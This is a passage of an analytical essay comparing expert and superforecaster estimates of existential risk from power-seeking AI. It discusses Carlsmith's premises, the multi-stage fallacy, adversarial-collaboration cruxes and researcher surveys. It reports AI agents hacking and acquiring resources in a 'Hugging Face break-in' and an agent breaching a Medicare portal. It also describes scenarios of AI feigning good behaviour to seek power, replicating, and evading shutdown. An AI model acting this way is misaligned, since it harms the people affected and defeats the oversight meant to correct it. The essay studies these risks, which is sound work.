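| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 15% | 0.4% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 86% | 65% |
| Levinstein | 65% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 12% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 72% | 30% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 40% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 50% | 40% | 50% | 20% | 3.5% |
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.15% | 0.00002% |
| Wallace | 30% | 95% | 75% | 71% | 2% |
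| Anonymous engineer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 9% | 2% |

Only three of the ten reviewers rated disempowerment less likely than alignment difficulty. Six rated alignment difficulty less likely, and Tarsney gave both 50%. In this respect, the reviewers look quite unlike the superforecasters.

However, the count ignores high-impact failures, which also belong to the later steps. The anonymous engineer gave such failures only a 10% chance, because they expected warning shots and feedback to let people correct the problem early, but rated disempowerment at 90% if the failures did occur. The count places this engineer among those whose greatest doubt is about alignment difficulty.

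Multiplying the probabilities for high-impact failures and disempowerment gives the probability that AI disempowers humanity if alignment is hard. This product is lower than the figure for alignment difficulty for six reviewers, higher for three, and equal for Garfinkel. Among the superforecasters, it is lower for 19 and higher for one. A product of two probabilities can't exceed either of them, so this measure is more likely to show doubt about the later steps. Even so, a large majority of the superforecasters is on the same side under both measures, while the majority of reviewers switches from one side to the other.

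Some of the ten are not sceptics, so the count is less informative than the reasons they gave. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who later helped write *AI 2027*, gave at least 75% to every premise in the table. Levinstein and Nanda doubted disempowerment more than alignment difficulty, but their overall estimates were still higher than Carlsmith's.

### Aschenbrenner: rivals would correct the problem

Aschenbrenner accepts Carlsmith's figures for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, although he expects most misalignment to be subtle. His main doubts are about disempowerment and catastrophe. He sees society as a collection of badly behaved agents that keep one another in check. He considers China very misaligned, and it has a powerful military and the brainpower of 1.4 billion people, but it has not taken over the world. Amazon is also powerful, and society still directs it towards roughly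 useful ends.

He expects a misaligned AI to face many other capable systems. People could use specialised AIs to defend their networks, stop shipments of computer chips, and bomb data centres if necessary. He thinks it would be especially easy to tell one AI to fight another, since the American and Chinese armed forces would both want systems that do that. He worries more about a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and about long-term deception by many systems that all fail in the same way.

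Carlsmith, whose replies appear inside the review, answers that people could lose control even if AIs never united. No single human has taken over the world, and humans constantly compete with one another, but chimpanzees have almost no say in what happens to them. He imagines a world of equally powerful AIs, each trying to get more clicks for a different website. They might keep one another in check forever while people became too weak to compete with any of them.

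This fills a gap in the replies to Barnett and Hanson, because it requires no collusion. Rivalry among AIs protects people only if people and the systems they control remain serious competitors. Carlsmith thinks aligned AIs could keep people competitive, but he expects their other advantages, such as control over chips, to be temporary if AI capabilities keep growing. He also points out that people who use one misaligned AI to fight another would have to give it more resources and freedom to help it win.

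The two also disagree about how society would respond to danger. Aschenbrenner thinks people are, if anything, too cautious about new technology. He notes that during the pandemic the United States paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over very rare side effects, and that no country ran human challenge trials in 2020, even though these might have brought vaccines months earlier. Carlsmith offers gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, as a counterexample. He also doubts that a warning shot would lead to a worldwide halt, because the failure would have to be frightening enough to stop a very profitable industry yet come from an AI too weak to succeed.

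Aschenbrenner gives catastrophe only a 50% probability, partly because of a selection effect. If people would fight hard against an AI with terrible goals and probably win, the AIs that take over will mostly be ones that people didn't much mind. Such an AI might, for example, maximise GDP but neglect opera. He compares this to the political party you dislike winning power. He also thinks an AI might end up with better values than ours.

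Carlsmith objects that in most cases where the earlier premises are true, people would have wanted to stop the AI and been unable to. The selection effect works only if stopping a bad AI is fairly easy. That is also Aschenbrenner's reason for doubting disempowerment, so he may have counted the same doubt twice. He says his 20% for disempowerment already covers mostly catastrophic cases. If he used Carlsmith's 95% for catastrophe, his overall estimate would double to about 1%.

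### Garfinkel: wrong goals without a wish for power

Garfinkel says his most important disagreement with Carlsmith is about alignment difficulty, a premise he gives a 15% probability. He imagines developers who punish a robot in training for anything close to violence and for using a door marked "FIRE EXIT". The training building has only one such door, so the robot learns to avoid that door rather than fire exits in general. In a new building, it walks through fire exits but still refuses to hurt anybody, so it is misaligned without seeking power.

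Garfinkel also contrasts AI training with human evolution, which often rewarded violence. Developers would almost never reward an AI for murder, and could often reward it for letting people switch it off. A system that began as a helpful assistant would have to change enormously to become capable of conquering the world. If it learned by trial and error, it would probably make clumsy attempts along the way, which people would notice and punish. He is less sure about a system that can plan, because it might work out a dangerous strategy internally without ever trying it where people could see.

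Carlsmith finds the robot a useful example and says that training AIs directly against bad forms of power-seeking is one of his main sources of optimism. He worries less that developers will reward visibly bad behaviour than that they will reward good behaviour that a system produces for bad reasons, such as hoping to gain power later. Such a system might never make the clumsy attempts.

Garfinkel's robot, like Carlsmith's misaligned electrical grid, illustrates a doubt about the later steps. His other argument, that consistently punishing violence would make a system reject it, raises a doubt about what training produces. His 15% estimate reflects both doubts.

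Thorstad's 0.1%, too, is hard to attribute to doubt about a single step. He has since granted that training will produce unintended goals, and his review asked for a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, so the figure can't reflect doubt about the training step alone. He also doubts that disempowerment would be permanent.

Of the six reviewers who gave alignment difficulty a lower probability than disempowerment, David Wallace is the most clearly sceptical about training. He suspects that researchers will need to understand an AI's goals to build such capable systems, and doubts that they will teach it goals through anything as crude as training data. But if alignment does prove hard, he thinks disempowerment is likely.

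Levinstein wanted Carlsmith to say more about the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AIs, and about advantages other than intelligence that people may have. He also raised the possibility that people would hand over power voluntarily, which would make disempowerment easier. A reviewer's probability for this premise can therefore reflect reasons both for and against it.

### Does multiplying many premises give too low an answer?

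Several reviewers thought the weaknesses Carlsmith acknowledges in his method would make his estimate of the risk too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares calls the problem the multi-stage fallacy.

Reluctance to give very high probabilities can greatly lower the product. If each of six premises has a probability of 95%, the product is about 74%. A cautious forecaster who gave each premise 80% would get about 26%.

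So can treating linked premises as independent. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the careless world, each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance of happening, and in the careful world each has a 10% chance. Before anyone knows which world they live in, each step has a 50% chance, so a forecaster who multiplied those figures would get

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

But the true probability of all three is

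0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³ = 36.5%

If the first step happens, it is evidence that this is the careless world, so the probability of the second step should rise to 82% and that of the third to 89%. Making these adjustments for six premises takes discipline.

Soares gave 85% to the first premise, 95% to the next two combined, and 95% to catastrophe if all three are true. These multiply to 77%, and he thinks the true figure is higher. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. Lifland suggested that estimates may also be biased because people imagine one AI attempting a takeover and find success unlikely. To be safe, though, the world must reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could disempower humanity, and that becomes harder as more developers gain the ability to deploy one.

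This worry weakens Carlsmith's 5% more than it explains the superforecasters' much lower estimate. A forecaster who avoids extreme numbers should also avoid very low ones, so that habit would, if anything, have raised the superforecasters' 5% for disempowerment. It is more plausible that they failed to imagine the earlier premises being true. Someone who has really pictured power-seeking AIs doing a trillion dollars of damage might put the chance of disempowerment well above 5%. But even if the superforecasters had considered disempowerment certain after such damage, their other five figures would multiply to only 4.2%, still below Carlsmith's 5%.

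### Why the stated 1% differs from the multiplied 0.2%

In the final round, the superforecasters' median answer for all six premises together was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the individual premises. This gap does not necessarily measure the multi-stage fallacy directly, but Good Judgment did ask the forecasters whether multiplying gave them a higher or lower answer than estimating directly.

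However, the product of the median forecasts for each premise need not equal the median of the forecasters' own products, even when every forecaster is consistent. Suppose there are two premises and three forecasters. One gives 90% and 10%, another gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 50% to both. The median for each premise is 50%, and these medians multiply to 25%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, so the median product is 9%.

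The first round had a gap in the opposite direction, with the medians multiplying to 0.9% while the median stated answer was 0.3%. A tendency for multiplication to give answers that are too low can't explain both gaps.

Some individuals also gave inconsistent forecasts. One AI expert gave an overall probability of 15%, though their probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.4%. Another gave 5%, about 700 times the product of their probabilities for the premises. These experts may have been thinking of catastrophes outside the six premises, although the question concerned only cases where all six are true.

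*Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* also reports a higher estimate, from a separate question. The panel gave a 40% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking, by 2070. If AGI did arrive by then, they gave a 6% chance that losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply a 2.4% chance (0.40 × 0.06). This doesn't contradict the 1%, because the question covers an extra 130 years and doesn't require Carlsmith's six premises. But it does make "the superforecasters' estimate" ambiguous unless the question is given too.

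### Counting the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, divide the problem differently. They start from the ways humanity might survive and ask sceptics to say which one they are relying on. There are four:

- *Technical plateau.* Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- *Cultural plateau.* Humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
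- *Alignment.* Extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
- *Oversight.* Some powerful AIs do have such a reason, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Each is a layer of protection, and humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is therefore the product of the four chances of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. In the examples below, the middle columns give the chance that each layer works:

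| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although their figures for each layer differ only by a factor of nine. Cappelen and colleagues also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives each layer between a 5% and a 25% chance of working. (Their text puts the resulting range at 24% to 81%, but 0.75⁴ is about 32%, so the lower end should be 32%.)

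They argue that dismissing the risk takes a lot of confidence. Someone who thinks the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity must still accept a 20% chance that extremely powerful AI arrives. To keep the probability of destruction below 5%, that person must also think alignment and oversight together have at least a 75% chance of working.

The superforecasters were much more confident about protection at the later steps than the strong optimist, whose view Cappelen and colleagues consider unreasonable. If alignment proves hard, the superforecasters' figures give a 0.25 × 0.05 = 1.25% chance of disempowerment, or a 98.75% chance that people keep control. The strong optimist gives oversight only a 90% chance of working.

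Much of the difference may come from the time horizon. The superforecasters were looking ahead to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider the next few thousand years. If a 1.25% risk recurred every fifty years, the chance of at least one disempowerment over two thousand years would be about 40%. Cappelen and colleagues expect risk to accumulate in this way because people who monitor AIs make mistakes, shutdown switches can fail, and new capabilities may arrive before anyone has made them safe. They also expect developers to use any success in safety as a reason to build something more powerful.

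The survival scheme is better than Carlsmith's at showing what a sceptic hopes will happen, but worse at separating the sceptics in this dispute. Its alignment layer covers both AIs with the intended goals and AIs with strange goals that happen to leave people alone, so Belrose and Pope would rely on the same layer as a critic who expected misaligned AIs to have modest goals. The scheme also treats a standoff between rival misaligned AIs as a special case of oversight.

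Listing ways to survive does not avoid the multi-stage fallacy either. Both methods estimate the chance of catastrophe by multiplying a series of probabilities, and each extra layer can only lower the result. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working would cut the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Soares would put the burden on those who expect survival, because he thinks survival requires many things to go right.

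### Carlsmith's response, and the age of the forecasts

Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that their written arguments did not change his mind much, that their record is less proven on long-term questions, and that he already knew many thoughtful people were less worried than he was. Some experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's debates also kept their views after long arguments with superforecasters.

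He did become somewhat more doubtful of his own estimate. He reasons that if higher numbers from the panel would have made him more confident, lower numbers should make him less so. He also suspects that good forecasters' main advantage may be in how they weigh considerations, which written arguments don't always show. That is a good reason not to dismiss the panel's numbers just because its arguments look familiar.

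All these forecasts predate current AI systems. Aschenbrenner gave his views as of July 2021, and the superforecasters first answered two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In their final round, in May 2023, they still gave only a 12% chance of AGI by 2043. They had not seen agents complete days of software work, or hundreds of agents organise an attack on another company.

More capable systems would probably lead the superforecasters to raise their figures for timelines and incentives, but this alone would barely change the result. Even if both premises were now certain, the superforecasters' other four figures would multiply to only 0.29%. To reach a much higher estimate, they would have to raise their figures for the later premises. The Hugging Face break-in might lead them to raise their figure for high-impact failures. Its effect on their figure for disempowerment is harder to guess,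 because OpenAI missed several warnings but people still contained the attack.

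## Surveys and structured debates about why experts disagree

A forecaster who gives a premise a low probability shows which step they doubt, but not what evidence would change their mind. The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to identify that evidence by having people who disagree about AI debate each other. It began with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022.

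### A tournament that changed few minds

The tournament had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and the rest experts on AI or other threats to humanity. They worked in teams and could win prizes for good written arguments. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for disasters caused by AI before 2100:

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of people die within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
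| Fewer than 5,000 people are left alive | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

A follow-up survey suggests that much of the gap came from different expectations about timing. Among its respondents, the experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 2%, about nine times the superforecasters' 0.225%. When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070, the medians rose to 6% and 1%. When they also extended the period to 2200, the medians were 7% and 3%, a little more than a twofold difference.

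The teams argued mostly about whether advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a way to kill everyone. Like the RAND team, sceptics stressed how hard it would be to reach remote communities, and also that people would defend themselves. Some also expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because giving it control would look too risky. Hadshar lists misalignment as a less central topic, on which sceptics mainly argued that safety research would grow and that AI could help with it. Hadshar's summary covers teams and doesn't count individuals, but it suggests that doubts about the later steps got more attention than doubts about training.

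The superforecasters still cared about AI risk despite their low estimates. When the institute asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share.

### Eight weeks of argument

Some readers of the results suspected that the superforecasters had never properly understood the case for AI risk. The institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

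The institute recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people who were concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The organisers expected everyone in the concerned group to put the risk above 10%. The gap between the groups reflects whom the institute invited, so it isn't evidence of how common either view is.

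Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The two groups debated online, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each group could describe the other's arguments much as that group would itself.

The two groups still disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to receive from governments and the public after the release of GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

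The project's definition of existential catastrophe was narrower than Carlsmith's. It covered human extinction and a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A future in which AI permanently ruled over eight billion people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast because they had come to think a takeover was more likely to leave people alive. The sceptics' 0.12% therefore excludes disempowerment without extinction or such a collapse, and they might have given a much higher figure for disempowerment overall.

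The groups' disagreement went beyond whether a few people would survive. When the institute asked about the probability of AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median estimates were 1% and 32%.

### What would change each group's mind

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, questions whose answers would change a person's estimate of the risk. The organisers turned the best ideas into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. Participants said how likely they thought each event was and what their estimate of the risk would be if it happened.

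A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way and a large effect on the estimate. For example, Alice might put the risk at 20% and see a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If it does, her estimate will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, it will fall to 15.7%. The question is useful because either answer would change her estimate noticeably. A question about an event that would sharply raise her estimate, but that she considered almost impossible, would be much less useful.

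The table gives some of the most informative questions, with each group's median estimates. "Risk" means the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
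| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| METR or a similar group finds that leading models can replicate, gain resources and evade deactivation | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 25% / 25% | 20% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| Developers try to disable or destroy an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
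| An AI intentionally changes or heavily influences an election result | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.1% |

Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group and the sceptics had almost entirely different cruxes. Four of the concerned group's top five were about alignment or dangerous abilities, and the fifth was about war between major powers. The sceptics cared more about lethal technology and about seeing an AI do harm in pursuit of power.

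This is some of the best evidence that the sceptics' doubts are mainly about the later steps, but it has a weakness. A solution to alignment would leave the median sceptic's estimate at 0.1%, as one would expect from somebody who thinks a misaligned AI couldn't kill everyone, but also from somebody who already assumes that developers will solve alignment. The question about lethal technology distinguishes these two people better, because the answer matters only to someone whose confidence rests partly on how hard it is to kill everyone. The median sceptic's risk estimate would be four times as high after a positive answer as after a negative one. The median concerned participant's estimate would not change, perhaps because they take it for granted that a very capable AI would find a method.

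The concerned group's cruxes are also not purely about alignment. Two of its top five are versions of the METR question, which is about models' abilities rather than their goals. Even a perfectly aligned model could have the ability to copy itself without ever using it.

For each group, the most informative question was whether people it trusted would change their minds. The concerned group trusted alignment researchers, and the sceptics trusted other superforecasters. This result doesn't show which step either group doubts, since the people they trust could change their minds for any reason.

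The institute found a similar pattern in a separate project. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people, nearly all of them experts, and turned their ideas into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then judged how informative the questions were. The top question was about AI causing large-scale deaths while society failed to respond effectively. By the project's measure, it was more than 20 times as informative as a popular question about whether efforts to align superhuman AI would succeed. Another highly ranked question was whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The experts also valued questions about concrete harm, but were more interested in alignment than the superforecasters were. McCaslin and colleagues call this weak evidence because there were so few participants.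 All the experts were also very concerned about AI, so the difference may come from their level of concern rather than their expertise.

### Why no single crux would settle the matter

The METR question brought the two groups slightly closer together than any other question did. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a sceptic they call Blake, who puts the risk at 0.2%, and a concerned participant they call Yael, who puts it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If an evaluator finds the dangerous abilities by the end of 2030, Yael's estimate will rise to 30.5% and Blake's will hardly change, which widens the gap to 30.3 points. If no evaluator finds them by then, Yael's estimate will fall to 19.4% and the gap will narrow to 19.2 points.

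Combining their views gives about a 22.2% chance that an evaluator will find the abilities. The gap they should expect afterwards is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

The best crux in the project would narrow the gap by about one point, from nearly 23 points to an expected 21.5, according to Rosenberg and colleagues. Most of the expected narrowing comes from Yael being reassured when nothing happens.

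Someone with a very low estimate can't expect to change it much. A consistent forecaster who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to learning something that raises it to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The sceptics' small expected changes follow partly from this arithmetic, so they don't show that the sceptics were stubborn.

Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the groups reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that the positions themselves might explain this difference, because anyone predicting a break with the past needs a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic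 can point to the past. Another reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned group, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong whatever the reason for making them.

### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main things the groups disagreed about, which belong to different parts of the argument for catastrophe:

- *How long it will take for AI to far surpass humans in every relevant field.* This is a doubt about timelines, so it comes before both the training step and the later steps.
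- *How often AI systems will develop goals that might lead to human extinction.* This combines two doubts. A system might lack such a goal because training gave it the goals its developers intended, or because its unintended goals were modest.
- *Whether killing everyone will remain difficult for an advanced AI.* This is a doubt about success in gaining power, or more exactly about whether an AI could cause extinction.
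- *How well society will respond to the danger.* This belongs to the later steps too, and is close to the argument that institutions will hold a misaligned system in check.

Two of the four clearly concern steps after training, and none concerns training alone. When the sceptics listed their own best arguments, they similarly wrote that many things would have to go wrong, that extinction is hard to bring about, and that nobody has shown why an AI would want to harm large numbers of people. Some also expected researchers to solve alignment, so not all of them had conceded the training step.

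Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, so the sceptics' doubt about timelines is fairly narrow. But the groups gave the institute very different dates for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The median sceptic therefore expected something close to disempowerment, but in about four centuries, and did not necessarily expect it to be a disaster.

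The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a range of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below four out of ten. Some could come from accidents or misuse, so the figures aren't estimates of takeover. But they suggest that many of these sceptics were more doubtful that catastrophe would happen this century than that it could happen at all.

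### What has happened since the forecasts

The Hugging Face break-in is relevant to two of the cruxes. A "yes" on the METR question would require an evaluator to conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acquired some resources, but they still depended on OpenAI's computers. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's judgement that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. The attack is therefore partial evidence for a "yes", which the median sceptic in 2023 thought 1% likely.

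The question about disabling an AI after it seeks power may be closer to a "yes", because OpenAI stopped using the research model behind most of the attack. A similar question from McCaslin and colleagues includes hacking and infiltrating key systems among its examples of power-seeking, and the agents did both. A sceptic could reply that the agents were trying to pass a test and that OpenAI suspended the model without destroying it. Even a clear "yes" would make little difference, since the median sceptic would then put the risk at only 0.2%.

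Laboratory experiments would probably persuade the groups even less. Participants estimated the chance that researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models independently adopting the subgoals that instrumental convergence predicts, such as self-preservation. The concerned group put it at 65% and the sceptics at 14%, but the question had no value as a crux for the median person in either group. One concerned participant thought such a result would be easy to produce. A sceptic wrote, "To me this just means AI will not be trusted to be agentic." This sceptic would accept the evidence about the models' motives but expect people to respond by not letting AI act on its own.

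More deadly incidents might raise the sceptics' risk estimates, but they could raise or lower the concerned group's. If AI killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%. The concerned group's would be 17%, lower than if no such events had happened. Yet the same group had said 37% in a ten-minute version of the question. With more thought, the group may have given more weight to the response such events would provoke, or its answers may simply have been unstable.

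Both superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. According to the You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a follow-up in September 2025 found that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to benchmark results that AI went on to achieve. This weakens the part of the superforecasters' scepticism that depends on slow progress. It is much weaker evidence that they were wrong about how society would respond or how hard it is to kill everyone.

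### Agreeing with an objection and relying on it

The adversarial collaboration studied 22 carefully chosen people in depth. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked a broader group simpler questions. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 people sampled, two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9% worked on AI safety.

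Field took the statements in the survey from interviews. In 2022, Vael Gates put the standard arguments for existential risk to about 100 AI researchers and recorded their responses. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the top nine into statements that people could agree or disagree with. Six of the nine bear on the argument for catastrophe:

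| Statement | Agreed | Step it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | Timelines |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | Timelines, for those who disagree |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | Training step |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | Power-seeking, for those who disagree |
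| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | Success in gaining power |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | No particular step |

The statement about tools belongs to the training step because a system with no goals can't have the wrong ones. But some people may have read it differently. Someone who expects AI to pursue the tasks it is given, without any drive to survive or gain power, could agree with the statement and doubt only the later steps.

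The sample is too small for 37% and 35% to show that the training step and the later steps trouble experts about equally. The figures differ by about two people, and chance alone could easily change either one by nine percentage points. The two groups could also overlap almost completely or not at all.

People can agree with an objection without relying on it. A researcher might think both that AIs will be mere tools and that we can always turn them off. If she learned that AIs do develop their own goals, she might remain just as calm because of the off switch. Her doubt would then rest on a later step in the argument for catastrophe, even though she had agreed with both statements. To detect this, a survey would have to ask how she would judge the risk if one of her beliefs turned out to be false, which is roughly what the adversarial collaboration did.

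Field found that people who saw AI as a tool also tended to believe they could turn it off and that others overstated the risks. Someone with a general impression that AI is ordinary software might agree with all three without having considered each separately. In the whole sample, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew little more than the name.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with AI safety. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" well (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the others. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, so the concern may have come first. Reading a short passage on AI safety barely changed respondents' views. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration had spent a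 median of 80 hours on the subject and still put the risk near 0.1%, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation.

### The 3% who worry most about existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports a much larger survey, which collected answers from 4,260 researchers in June and July 2024, with a response rate of 7.6%. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers mentioned existential risk, another 4.0% mentioned alignment and control, and 1.0% mentioned disempowerment. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

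Some of the 97% may accept the argument for catastrophe, because a researcher could think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, half of those who answered put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5% or more, as reported in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

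O'Donovan and colleagues think their results show that researchers mostly see AI as "normal technology", in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense. Some answers do fit this view. One respondent was worried about how people would use systems much less intelligent than a superintelligence, not about a superintelligent AI going rogue. But a ranking of worries doesn't show why existential risk came low. A researcher might leave it out because they think that AGI is impossible, that training will probably go well, or that people could contain a misaligned system. Beliefs about AGI do matter, since 5% of those who thought it inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

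The AI Impacts survey has a similar limitation. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part, partly because some questions told people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at every task. Grace replied that it is worth knowing whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. That is reasonable, but a single probability for the whole sequence of events doesn't show which step a researcher doubts.

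Low response rates add to the uncertainty, because people with strong views may be more likely to answer. Event audiences can be even more self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of 89 people at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. After the event, their median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development was 70%, nearly 600 times the sceptics' final estimate in the adversarial collaboration.

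## Which step published critics attack

An essay usually shows what its author relies on better than a survey answer does, because a writer has to decide which argument to put first. Seventeen critical texts from 2021 to 2026 are enough to show which arguments some well-known critics rely on most.

### How the count works

Each text is by one or more named people who argue that AI catastrophe is less likely than many fear, or that people are wrong to focus on it. Nobody appears twice. Ten of the texts contribute to the dispute over Carlsmith's premises and instrumental convergence. The other seven are an interview, a podcast and five responses from the autumn of 2026. The critics do not include Tarsney and Amodei, because both criticise particular arguments but take the risk seriously.

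The main step is the one that the text's central claim denies. If an author lists several arguments without ranking them, the first one decides. A second step counts only if the author gives a separate reason for doubting it. There are five possibilities:

- *Capability.* AI far beyond human ability will not arrive, or will not arrive soon.
- *Training step.* Training will mostly produce the goals developers intended.
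- *Too little power.* A misaligned system could not get the means to take over.
- *Checks from others.* Rivals, laws or institutions would stop a misaligned system, or make peace more profitable for it.
- *Limited goals.* A system with unintended goals would still have no wish to disempower people. This includes the claim that a very intelligent AI would care about people anyway, unless the author gives training the credit.

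The sample is hand-picked and supports no percentage for critics in general.

### The responses of autumn 2026

Many of the newest texts are responses to a burst of warnings in September 2026. Franzen (2026) recounts in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, then put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade above 10%.

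Franzen, a technology journalist writing for VentureBeat, replies that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. If such an AI did attack, he says, people could fight back with comparably powerful AIs on their side. He worries more about people using AI to hurt one another.

Two other commentators criticise the focus of the warnings and the motives behind them. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, argues that an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare portal shows that the real danger is mundane, and that the labs' fixation on a future "machine god" makes this danger worse. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, a commentary for Fortune, argues that most people who call AI dangerous need it to be dangerous because that makes them important.

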